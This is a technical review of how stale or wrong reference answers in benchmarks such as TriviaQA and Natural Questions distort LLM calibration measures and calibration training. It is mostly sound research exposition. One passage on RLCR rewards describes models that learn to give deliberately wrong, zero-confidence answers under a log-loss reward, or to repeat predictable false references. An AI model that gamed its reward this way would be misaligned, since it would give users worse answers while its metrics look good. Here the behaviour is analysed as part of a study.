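*When Benchmarks Age*, by Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), examines outdated reference answers in five benchmarks, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It found that the reference answers to 37.05% of time-sensitive items in TriviaQA and 24.19% of those in Natural Questions no longer matched the facts in July 2025.

The researchers first used an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. The model classified each question three times, and the researchers used the majority label. On 150 questions that three people also labelled, the model found every time-sensitive one but wrongly flagged 15 others.

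A second pipeline looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. It searched Wikipedia first and the wider web if necessary, with up to 15 searches per question. A language model then compared the benchmark's reference answer, the retrieved current answer and the tested model's answer in pairs.

From these comparisons, Jiang and colleagues calculate three measures, each as a share of the time-sensitive questions:

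- The *dataset drift score* is the share of questions whose reference differs from the current answer. The 37.05% and 24.19% are drift scores.
- The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share of questions for which the model gives the current answer but does not match the reference. These are right answers marked wrong.
- The *temporal alignment gap* is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the references. It is positive if the model's knowledge is closer to the present than the benchmark is.

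The size of the time-sensitive subset changes the picture completely:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the set | 11,313 | 7,830 |
| Time-sensitive | 2.22% (about 251) | 10.19% (about 798) |
| Of these, reference differs from current answer | 37.05% (93) | 24.19% (193) |
| Share of the whole set | 0.8% | 2.5% |

TriviaQA has the higher drift score, but Natural Questions has three times as large a share of outdated references overall.

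Even these shares are probably too high. Three annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.52% accurate. A wrong retrieved answer will usually differ from the reference, which makes a correct reference look outdated. If 10.48% of the retrieved answers are wrong, these errors are spread evenly, and a wrong answer never matches the reference, the drift scores fall to about 30% for TriviaQA and 15% for Natural Questions, or 0.7% and 1.6% of the whole sets. The drift score also includes references that were wrong from the start, because it only compares the reference with the current answer. However, more answers will have changed since July 2025.

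Outdated references cause labelling errors in both directions, since they also match the answers of a model whose knowledge is equally old. The published percentages allow a count of both errors for the 251 time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA:

| Model | Current answer, marked wrong | Not the current answer, marked right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 31 |
| Ministral-8B | 46 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34 | 24 |
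| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 40 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, outdated reference answers caused more wrong answers to be marked correct than correct answers to be marked wrong. This is an exception, since faulty items mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong. How often outdated references penalize correct answers depends on how recent the model's knowledge is. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones should give more current answers and lose more points for them.

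The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a model's measured accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, 50 correct answers are marked wrong and 31 wrong answers are marked correct, a net loss of 19 out of 11,313, or less than 0.2 percentage points. A model trained on these labels would still be trained on all 81 wrong ones.

The same calculation fails for Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini's answer matched exactly one of the two stored answers, the reference or the current answer, on 280 questions. That should be possible only where the two stored answers differ, but according to the drift score they differ on only 193 questions. The comparisons are therefore inconsistent on at least 87 questions. A likely cause is that the answers vary in detail, so a grader can accept "2018" as a match for "May 2018" in one comparison and reject a similar pair in another. This makes the 24% misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini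 on Natural Questions doubtful, although the drift score does not depend on the model's answers.

Giving a model the original source text can make its answers more outdated. BoolQ, another benchmark in the study, pairs yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia passages. Without the passages, Ministral-8B's alignment gap was +4.9 points, meaning its answers were closer to current facts than to the references. With them, the gap was −15.8 points, because the model followed the old text. If a calibration test supplied the original Wikipedia pages with Natural Questions, the model could likewise repeat outdated facts with high confidence, and the grader would mark them correct, making the model's calibration look excellent.

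### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The audits measure different things in different samples:

| Audit | Sample | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 50 and 50 questions where raters accepted an unmatched answer | wrong references | 2% and 6% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | 493 right answers that a string match rejected | ambiguous questions and wrong references | 14% |
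| Wang, Cheng and colleagues | 3,610 Natural Questions and 2,000 TriviaQA items | changeable answers and garbled references | 16.3% and 3.1% |
| Wang, Hofweber and colleagues | 100 TriviaQA items, half from a contrast set | wrong references | 3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | about 251 TriviaQA and 798 Natural Questions items, all time-sensitive | references that differ from current answers | 37.05% and 24.19% |

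The choice of sample alone can produce most of this spread. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, 20 of them with false references, and be used to test a model that knows the truth 90% of the time and never matches a false reference. If the grader always applies the references correctly, it will mark the model wrong on all 20 of those questions and on 98 of the others. An auditor who samples from all the questions at random will find that about 2% of the references are false, while one who samples only from the answers marked wrong will find about 17%. If the model knew the truth only 60% of the time, it would make 392 mistakes on the other questions, and the second auditor would find about 5%.

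In samples of right answers that the grader rejected, like those of Min and colleagues and Kamalloo and colleagues, the share of rejections caused by false references also depends on the quality of the grader. The better model in this example gives 18 right answers to the questions with false references and 882 to the others. If the grader also rejects 10% of the 882 for their wording, false references account for 17% of all rejected right answers. If it rejects only 1%, they account for 67%, even though the benchmark is the same.

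Adding the audits' rates works no better than averaging them, because their categories overlap. A question about the latest season of a television series is ambiguous and time-sensitive, and its reference answer is probably outdated, so three audits would count it under three headings. Some of their definitions also conflict. Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed every question whose answer might change, but most of the references that Jiang and colleagues classed as time-sensitive still matched the current answer.

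Both studies that applied the same rules to the two sets found a larger share of questions with changeable answers in Natural Questions than in TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the evidence is compatible with a few percent of references being wrong, a similar share being incomplete and just under 1% being outdated. For Natural Questions, none of these audits gives a usable rate of wrong references, and the measured amount of ambiguity depends on who judges it.

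A single fault rate for each benchmark would not be enough to correct a calibration figure anyway, because the share of right answers marked wrong also varies from model to model. The hand-made labels of Estienne and colleagues make this visible. They compared them with automatic labels for the same 455 questions, which came from a string match followed, where that failed, by Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the grader:

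| Model and prompt | Marked wrong automatically | Marked wrong by hand | Right answers marked wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer only | 34 | 20 | 3% |
| Ministral 8B, answer and confidence | 142 | 105 | 11% |
| Ministral 8B, answer only | 168 | 108 | 17% |

The questions, references and grader were the same in all three rows. Asking Ministral to state its confidence along with its answer changed the share of right answers marked wrong by more than six percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had far fewer right answers marked wrong, but they made up 14 of its 34 apparent errors, or about 40%.

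## What the mathematics predicts

Researchers can use alpha and beta for a model on a benchmark to calculate how much errors in the reference answers change each calibration measure. The same errors affect ECE, the Brier score and AUROC differently, and training on faulty labels does a different kind of damage from testing on them.

### The false gap

Take all the answers to which a model gives the same confidence, and let m be the share of them that are truly right. The grader marks right a share 1 − alpha of the right answers and a share beta of the wrong ones, so the observed accuracy is

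(1 − alpha)m + beta(1 − m).

Hanada and Futami (2026) derive the same relation for labels from fallible human annotators in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. They also point out that a larger sample does not help in general, and that a majority vote among annotators may not help either. Testing ten times as many questions from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong accuracy, and three graders that follow the same false reference will all make the same mistake.

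For a perfectly calibrated model, m equals the stated confidence q. The reliability table then shows a gap between confidence and accuracy of

alpha × q − beta × (1 − q),

although the true gap is zero. Right answers marked wrong make the model look overconfident, and wrong answers marked right make it look underconfident. The two effects cancel where q is beta/(alpha + beta). With alpha at 5% and beta at 1%, that happens at about 17% confidence, which a good model seldom states. A calibrated model will therefore look overconfident nearly everywhere, and most of all on the answers it is surest of.

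Here is a calibrated model with 1,000 answers, an alpha of 5% and a beta of 0 (the fractions are expected values):

| Confidence | Answers | Truly right | Marked right | Observed accuracy | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 541.5 | 90.25% | 4.75 points |
| 70% | 250 | 175 | 166.25 | 66.5% | 3.5 points |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 57 | 38% | 2 points |

The true ECE is 0, and the measured ECE is 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.035 + 0.15 × 0.02 ≈ 0.040. For a calibrated model when beta is 0, the measured ECE equals the share of all answers that are right but marked wrong, here about 40 in 1,000.

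The Brier score of the same model rises from 0.117 to 0.146. When the grader marks a right answer wrong, that answer's contribution changes from (1 − q)² to q², where q is the model's stated confidence, a difference of 2q − 1. The mistake adds 0.90 to the sum of squared errors if the model stated 95%, but improves the score by subtracting 0.20 from the sum if the model stated 40%.

If a model is already miscalibrated, the false gap adds to the real one. A model that states 90% where it is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 10 points, and an alpha of 5% makes it look overconfident by 14. An underconfident model can look perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second model gives the same 1,000 answers as the one in the table but states 90.25%, 66.5% and 38%. It is underconfident in every row, with a true ECE of 0.040, but its measured ECE is 0, so a comparison on these labels would wrongly favor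 it over the model in the table.

No plausible value of alpha explains the ECE of 0.37 that Damani and colleagues measured after ordinary training, so the overconfidence of language models is real.

### Wrong keys among several options

In multiple choice, a few extra assumptions give beta as well. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis mainly about medical imaging, works out the case of k options. If a share e of the keys is wrong and the true accuracy is A, the observed accuracy is

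(1 − e)A + e(1 − A)/(k − 1).

The first term counts right answers to items with a sound key. The second counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key, which each of them does with probability 1/(k − 1). So alpha is e, and beta is e/(k − 1). With four options, 5% wrong keys and a true accuracy of 90%, the observed accuracy is 85.7%. A model that guesses at random scores 25% with or without the wrong keys. (Penso notes that only the accuracy in each row changes, since the model's confidence does not depend on the key.)

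The formula assumes that every item has exactly one correct option, that wrong keys are as common on items the model answers correctly as on items it gets wrong, and that a wrong key is equally likely to mark any of the false options as correct. The last assumption fails if the key contains a common mistake, because a model that errs will tend to make the same one. The formula does not cover items with an unclear question or several correct options.

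The virology questions in MMLU provide a rough check of the formula. Gema and colleagues found wrong answer keys for 33% of them, and the ten models scored 86% to 93% on the sound questions. From these figures, the formula predicts observed scores of 59% to 63%. The actual scores were 55% to 60%. Another 24% of the questions had other faults, which the formula leaves out and which probably explain the difference.

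### AUROC moves towards one half

AUROC compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong, so the effect of marking errors depends on the share of each group that is mismarked. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, 5% of right answers are marked wrong (alpha), and no wrong answers are marked right (beta). Of every 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and marked wrong, and 45 are right but marked wrong. Therefore, 31% of the 145 answers marked wrong are actually right.

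If one answer is drawn from each pile, the answer marked wrong really is wrong with probability 0.69. In that case, if the true AUROC is 0.90, the right answer has the higher confidence 90% of the time. With probability 0.31, both answers are right, and the one marked right has the higher confidence half the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.69 × 0.90 + 0.31 × 0.50, or about 0.78.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general version. Let r be the share of wrong answers among those marked right, and w the share of right answers among those marked wrong. Then

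measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − r − w) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Since w depends on how many real mistakes there are, the shrinkage gets worse as models get better. These are the figures for a true AUROC of 0.90, an alpha of 5% and a beta of 0:

| True accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Of these, truly right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 7% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 24% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 14.5% | 31% | 0.78 |
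| 97% | 7.9% | 62% | 0.65 |

A researcher who tested successive models on one old benchmark could conclude that the models were getting worse at telling what they know, when the only change was that a larger share of the answers marked wrong were actually right. Reference errors can also reverse the ranking of two models. A weak model with 60% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of 0.83, while a strong model with 90% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.78.

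Menon and colleagues nevertheless call AUROC "immune to corruption". They mean that the ranking of answers that scores best on faulty labels also scores best on true ones, although faulty labels can still change the AUROC value itself. This is correct, and it is useful for comparing two confidence measures on the same model's answers, because r and w are then identical for both measures and the measures keep their order. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result to some errors that vary from item to item, such as errors that are more common near the boundary between the two classes.

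### Errors that depend on confidence

The formulas for ECE and AUROC so far assume that the grader's mistakes are independent of confidence, so a right answer given with 40% confidence is as likely to be marked wrong as one given with 95%. We can see how much this assumption matters by returning to the calibrated model with 1,000 answers and changing how the roughly 40 mismarked answers are distributed across confidence levels.

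| Where the mismarked answers are | Measured ECE | Measured Brier score | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismarked answers | 0 | 0.117 | 0.81 |
| Spread evenly over the right answers | 0.040 | 0.146 | 0.76 |
| All at 95% confidence | 0.040 | 0.153 | 0.73 |
| All at 40% confidence | 0.040 | 0.109 | 0.87 |

The ECE is the same in the last three rows. AUROC can be well above or well below its true value, and in the last row the Brier score improves too. Label errors that coincide with low confidence make the model's confidence appear to separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than it does.

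*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening with grader errors. One common measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Some word-overlap graders also mark long answers down, even when they are right. A long right answer then gets low confidence and the label "wrong", which counts in favour of the confidence measure. The researchers tested eight measures of confidence with seven graders on four datasets and four models, and the ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Counting the words or letters of an answer was competitive under the word-overlap graders but came last when a language model did the grading.

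Four annotators also judged each answer in a sample of 450, and the language-model graders agreed with them most. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such graders. Their advice addresses wording and length but not false reference answers.

(They also describe AUROC as noisy but unbiased when errors do not depend on confidence, although they note that it may drift towards 0.5. By the formula of Menon and colleagues the drift is systematic, so "unbiased" applies at most to the ranking of methods.)

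Whether models have low confidence on faulty items seems to depend on the fault. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models graded educational assessments that human raters had also graded. All three were less confident where the raters disagreed. Claude Haiku's confidence, for instance, averaged 0.83 on those decisions and 0.91 on the unanimous ones. If a benchmark's contested items behave like this, its errors will be concentrated in the lower-confidence rows of the reliability table.

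Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated two kinds of ambiguity. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks context needed to answer it. When a question had several valid answers, the models spread their probability over them, so confidence was low even when the answer was right. When a question lacked context, the models often answered confidently.

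The study scored 16 measures of confidence by how well they identified the answers to reject, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Confidence that models stated in words scored 0.61 on single-answer questions, 0.26 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.42 on a mix of single-answer and unanswerable questions.

Benchmarks have both kinds of ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about a number of levels, where 256 (all the levels) and 21 (those before the difficulty stops rising) are both valid answers. A model may have low confidence in either answer if it divides probability between them, or high confidence in one if it doesn't consider the other.

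When a reference answer is plainly false, a correct answer that is marked wrong probably has high confidence. A model that knows the capital of Australia will answer "Canberra" with near certainty even if the benchmark lists "Sydney". Such errors match the table row where all the mismarked answers have 95% confidence, and they do the most harm to AUROC and the Brier score.

### What a model learns from faulty labels

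Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best to predict its labels. If an answer is truly right with probability p, the grader marks it right with probability

p′ = (1 − alpha)p + beta(1 − p).

Training therefore leads the model towards a confidence of p′. If the model is certain of an answer but cannot tell whether the item is faulty, its best confidence is 1 − alpha. With an alpha of 5%, the best confidence is therefore at most 95%.

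The same holds for the training method of Li and colleagues. They average the squared error over all possible confidence tokens, such as the numbers 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. They prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the token nearest to the true chance of the label "right". With an alpha of 5%, a model that is certain should therefore output 95. They also use a coarser scale from 0 to 9, on which 9 stands for 100% and 8 for about 89%. Since 95% is closer to 100%, the model should still output 9 on this scale, and the effect appears only when alpha exceeds about 5.6%.

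The ceiling of 1 − alpha applies only if the model cannot identify the items with wrong references. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, but 50 of the reference answers are wrong. If it cannot identify those 50, it minimises its Brier score against the references by stating 95% confidence in every answer. It then scores 0.0475 against the references and 0.0025 against the true answers. If it can identify them, it minimises its score by stating 100% confidence on the other 950 items and 0% on those 50. It then gets a perfect score of 0 against the references, but 0.05 against the true answers. Training on the references therefore favours a model that can identify the errors, even though its Brier score against the true answers is twenty times as high.

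How well a model can recognise a faulty item also depends on the type of fault. A garbled question is visibly faulty. For ambiguity, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports internal representations that appear to influence how ambiguous a model judges a text to be. But when a clear question has a false reference answer, nothing in the question indicates the error.

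Changing the loss function does not easily fix the calibration problems that label errors cause. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) analyses symmetric losses, an important family that resists label errors. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. When a model trains on such a loss to rank items, label errors only rescale the total loss and add a constant, so the best ranking stays the same. But minimizing a symmetric loss identifies only the more likely label, not its probability. The squared and logistic losses do recover a probability, but when the labels contain errors, it is the probability of the recorded label rather than the correct one.

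Recalibration has the same problem on a smaller scale. Recalibrating on faulty labels would lower the calibrated model's probabilities of 95%, 70% and 40% to 90.25%, 66.5% and 38%, and raise its true ECE from 0 to 0.040. Hanada and Futami warn that this kind of correction can make true calibration worse, and Penso reports this effect for temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number. A badly overconfident model would still benefit, because its probabilities would go from far too high to a few points too low.

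### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. Here the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z as the correctness label, the reward is

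z − (c − z)².

The first term pays for a match with the reference, and the second is the Brier penalty:

| Confidence | Reward if marked right | Reward if marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Damani and colleagues prove two results about the expected reward. For any given answer, it is highest when the confidence equals the probability that the answer matches the reference. Among answers with confidence set this way, the one most likely to match has the highest expected reward. A model therefore gains nothing by giving deliberately false answers at 0% confidence, even though these carry no penalty.

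The first part follows from the Brier score being proper, since the other term does not depend on confidence. For the second, let p be the probability of a match. The best confidence is then p, which gives an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) and an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so an answer that is more likely to match has a higher expected reward.

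The guarantee is sound, but it applies to the reference answers, and RLCR's training sets contain several kinds of error. Each HotpotQA question comes with eight paragraphs. These include both paragraphs that hold the answer for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so that the model is trained on some questions it should be unsure about.

A second training set has 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection. The researchers found that grading errors could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. This removes errors in comparing answers with references, but it doesn't remove false references. To avoid easy problems, they also kept only those that a small Llama model had solved at most 70% of the time. That filter probably raises the share of false references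 slightly, because a problem with a false reference has a recorded solve rate near zero and stays in. If 1% of the references were false and the filter removed half of the sound problems, the share of false references would double to about 2%.

For each question the model writes 32 responses, and training strengthens those with an above-average reward. Suppose the reference is false and none of the 32 responses matches it. Then z = 0 for all of them, their rewards differ only in the c² term, and the least confident responses get the highest rewards. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence in its answer, even if all 32 responses were correct.

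### Predictable and unpredictable errors

A false reference can change the model's answer only if the model can guess it. Most false references, like typing errors, follow no pattern that carries over to other questions. The true answer therefore remains the answer most likely to match the reference, and the model keeps giving it, but with less confidence.

Errors from outdated references can be predictable. Suppose a benchmark takes its answers from old Wikipedia pages, and the model has learned from the training questions roughly how old the pages are. Asked for the British monarch, it might assign a probability of 0.65 to the reference being Elizabeth II and 0.30 to it being Charles III. The expected rewards for these answers are 0.65² ≈ 0.42 and 0.30² = 0.09, so the model does best to answer "Elizabeth II" with 65% confidence. The theorem guarantees this result when answers are scored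 on whether they match the reference, even if the reference is wrong.

Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, also favours the outdated answer, because its expected reward is 0.65, compared with 0.30 for the true answer. The Brier penalty therefore does not cause this preference, but it does train the model to state a seemingly honest 65% confidence in the outdated answer.

| What the model can tell | Most rewarding answer | Most rewarding confidence |
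|---|---|---|
| Not which items are faulty | the true answer | at most 1 − alpha, on all items |
| Which items are faulty, but not what their references say | the true answer | near 0% on faulty items, up to 100% on the rest |
| What the false references say | the false reference | the probability of a match |

A pattern in the reference errors changes a model's answer only if it is strong enough to make a false answer more likely than the true one to match the reference. Jiang and colleagues found that 37% of TriviaQA's time-sensitive references no longer matched the facts. A model that could recognise a time-sensitive question, but not whether its answer had changed, would expect the current answer to match the reference 63% of the time and would do best to keep giving it. It would switch only when it had further evidence that the reference was outdated, for example if the question was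 about a record that had been broken many times since the reference was written.

Popular misconceptions are another candidate, if the people who wrote the references shared them. Memorisation is a third, because a model that sees the same questions many times can learn their false references. Even random errors then become predictable on those questions, though not on new ones. Damani and colleagues train for a single pass through the data, so memorisation should matter little for RLCR.

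Some predictable conventions in reference answers do no harm. A model trained with exact string matching learns to write "Mount Everest" if the references use that name. RLCR raised measured accuracy on HotpotQA from 40% to 62%, presumably in part because the model learned how the references are worded.

### Brier score or log loss

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. At confidence c, its penalty is −log c for an answer marked right and −log(1 − c) for one marked wrong (with natural logarithms here). Its expected penalty is lowest at the same confidence as the Brier score's, so it offers no protection from label errors. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize deviations from that confidence.

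Suppose a model is certain of its answers and alpha is 5%, so that the best confidence to state is 95%. Stating 99% instead raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0016, but raises the expected log loss by 0.041, about 26 times as much. At 100%, a single answer marked wrong has an infinite log loss but a Brier penalty of 1. The Brier score therefore puts little pressure on the model to learn the ceiling that false references impose, and the model may go on stating 99% or 100%. This would keep its stated confidence closer to the true figure, which is 100% in this case.

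Log loss has a worse defect when it replaces the Brier penalty in RLCR's reward. If an answer has probability p of matching the reference, its expected reward at the best confidence is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. False references raise the threshold further. With an alpha of 5%, the model needs to be about 68% sure that its answer is true before giving it earns more than a deliberately wrong one.

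Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a model predicts the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. When trained with log loss, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, resulting in 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE of 0. When trained with the Brier score, it reached 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log-loss model did not collapse this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier-score model, with 59.5% accuracy against 62.1% and an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03.

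These derivations describe the best possible strategy, which training may never find, as the HotpotQA result illustrates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that a model learns only from the confidences it states during training. The three models examined stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted the few values it usually stated to fit the average, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy was lower by 39.1% but mean confidence by only 9.7%.

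Such a model is unlikely to identify the faulty items and assign them 0% confidence. Its average confidence will still reflect the errors, because it learns to match the share of answers marked right.

### Why the usual test hides the damage

The training and test questions of a benchmark usually come from the same source. They share its websites or annotators, its date and often its grader, so they also share its errors. Here are the two models from the start of the section, with the second now standing for one that has learned its confidences from labels with an alpha of 5%:

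| Model | Stated confidences | ECE on faulty labels | ECE on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated to the truth | 95%, 70%, 40% | 0.040 | 0 |
| Calibrated to the labels | 90.25%, 66.5%, 38% | 0 | 0.040 |

On a test with the same errors, the learned underconfidence looks like perfect calibration. Predictable errors are even harder to detect, because a model can learn to reproduce them. If 20 of 1,000 test references are outdated and the model reproduces them all, its measured accuracy is two percentage points higher, and its true accuracy two points lower, than if it had answered those questions correctly.

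Testing on another benchmark helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those in the training data. If alpha is 5% in training and 2% in the test, the second model looks underconfident by about 2.4 points on average, when it is actually underconfident by 4. If alpha is 5% in both, the model again looks perfectly calibrated.

RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, with a measured accuracy of 62%. If alpha was 5% and beta was 0, the true accuracy was about 65%, and label errors alone would create a false gap of 0.033, about as large as the measured ECE. The true ECE could then be anywhere from 0 to about 0.06. On six other datasets, the model's ECE averaged 0.21, which is far too large for label errors of this size to explain.

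## The same confidences scored before and after correction

The most direct way to test these predictions is to keep a model's answers and confidences fixed, correct the labels, and recompute the calibration figures. Any change then comes from the labels alone. One small study has done this for TriviaQA, though it reports calibration only after the correction. Two larger studies also kept the confidences fixed, but they changed the grader rather than the reference answers.

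### A hundred TriviaQA questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 questions drawn from the first 1,000 in TriviaQA's validation set. In one reply, each model gave a short answer and its confidence in that answer. In a second call, it gave the probability that the answer was true. Each model also answered every question three more times, and the share of these answers that matched the first one served as another measure of confidence.

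The researchers graded the answers by string match against TriviaQA's list of aliases. They then read every answer marked wrong, relabelled seven as right, and dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed.

| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the string match marked wrong | 14 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Relabelled as right | 4 | 3 |
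| Dropped as disputed | 1 | 1 |
| Errors left | 9 of 99 | 8 of 99 |
| Accuracy before the audit | 86% | 88% |
| Accuracy after the audit | 90.9% | 91.9% |

The string match had therefore marked 4 of DeepSeek's 90 right answers wrong, an alpha of 4.4%, and 3 of Sonnet's 91, an alpha of 3.3%. With so few cases, DeepSeek's true alpha could be between about 1% and 11%. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's apparent errors and exactly a quarter of Sonnet's were right answers.

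### Wording or reference?

Meyer and colleagues name three of the corrected cases. In two of them, the reference answer was fine, but the string match failed to pair "Hazell" with "James Hazell" and "Dolenz, The Monkees" with "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)". In the third, the reference answer for the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors was ten. The model answered eight, and the researchers judged the model right.

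The Connors example is weak evidence that TriviaQA stores false answers, because the paper does not quote the question. Connors won eight Grand Slam titles in singles and two in men's doubles, so the reference answer of ten is false if the question asks about singles. If it asks only about "titles", the question is ambiguous and both eight and ten are fair answers. Marking "eight" as an error would be harsh in either case.

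Of the named cases, two are grader errors, one has a reference answer that may be defensible, and one is a question with no settled answer. At least one other correction is not described. A strong language model would probably have accepted both "Hazell" and "Dolenz", which means much of the rise in accuracy comes from correcting string-match errors rather than errors in the benchmark. By contrast, the 100-item audit by Wang, Hofweber and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and the remaining disputes were mostly about the references.

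### The missing "before" figures

According to Meyer and colleagues, the corrections substantially improve apparent calibration. They print calibration scores only for the corrected labels, but the number of corrections limits what the earlier scores can have been. These are the figures for the confidence that the models stated with their answers, on the same 99 questions:

| | DeepSeek, before (calculated) | DeepSeek, after | Sonnet, before (calculated) | Sonnet, after |
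|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.9% | 90.9% | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| ECE | at most 0.069 | 0.029 | at most 0.078 | 0.048 |
| Brier score | at most 0.083 | 0.042 | at most 0.079 | 0.049 |
| AUROC | about 0.82 | 0.956 | about 0.82 | 0.937 |

Changing one label out of 99 moves the ECE or the Brier score by at most 1/99, or 0.010. The Brier score moves by that much when the model stated 100% confidence. The AUROC estimates use the formula of Menon and colleagues. Four of the 13 DeepSeek answers marked wrong were right, which shrinks AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 31%. For Sonnet, 3 of 11 were right, which shrinks it by 27%. If the models were most confident in the mismarked answers, AUROC before correction was even lower.

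For a calibrated model, the predicted false gap is the share of all answers that are right but marked wrong, here 4.0 points for DeepSeek and 3.0 for Sonnet. The measured shift in accuracy is the same size, but only because both come from the same count. A real test of the theory would need the confidences of the seven relabelled answers, which the paper does not list. The counts do show that the label errors were about as large as the calibration error that remained after the correction.

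Correcting the labels can make a calibration score worse. When asked in the second call whether its answers were true, DeepSeek gave an average probability of 77.6%. It was underconfident by 13.3 points, since its corrected accuracy was 90.9%. On the original labels, the average gap would have been only 9.3 points, because right answers marked wrong lower the measured accuracy and make the underconfidence look smaller than it is.

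With only eight or nine errors per model, chance has a large effect on all these figures. The study sorts 99 answers into ten groups of about ten, so even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 95% every time would show an ECE of about 0.06 on average, more than either model's corrected score. Meyer and colleagues say that so few errors cannot support firm comparisons between the confidence measures.

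The audit also skipped the answers that the string match had accepted, so the corrections could only raise accuracy. If DeepSeek had repeated one false reference answer with near certainty, correcting that label could have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to about 0.86.

A second test in the same study used a language model as the grader, with no stored reference answers, and the grading was no better. DeepSeek wrote 100 short claims about 20 people, and Sonnet checked them against Wikipedia articles without seeing the confidences. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and overturned 15, so three quarters of the apparent errors were the grader's mistakes.

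Another problem with the agreement measure is that it uses the same string match as the grading. If a model first answers "Hazell" and then "James Hazell" three times, the first answer can be marked wrong and also get an agreement score of zero. On uncorrected labels, the zero would seem to correctly indicate an error. Correcting the label removes this false credit but leaves the agreement score too low.

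### Changing only the grader

Santilli and colleagues tested this kind of shared error on a larger scale. They had four small open models answer questions from TriviaQA, NQ-open, SimpleQA and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. They told the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, whereas most reference answers in such benchmarks are one or two words long.

One popular grader, ROUGE-L F1, handles this mismatch badly. It combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. For a one-word reference that appears in an answer of n words, the score is 2/(n + 1). Several earlier studies of confidence set the pass mark at 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", the results are:

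| Answer | Words | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 1.00 | right |
| Canberra, Australia | 2 | 0.67 | right |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 6 | 0.29 | wrong |

This is why counting words did so well under such graders. The measures whose standing changed most were the probability of the whole answer, perplexity (which averages over the answer's tokens and so removes most of the effect of length), and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

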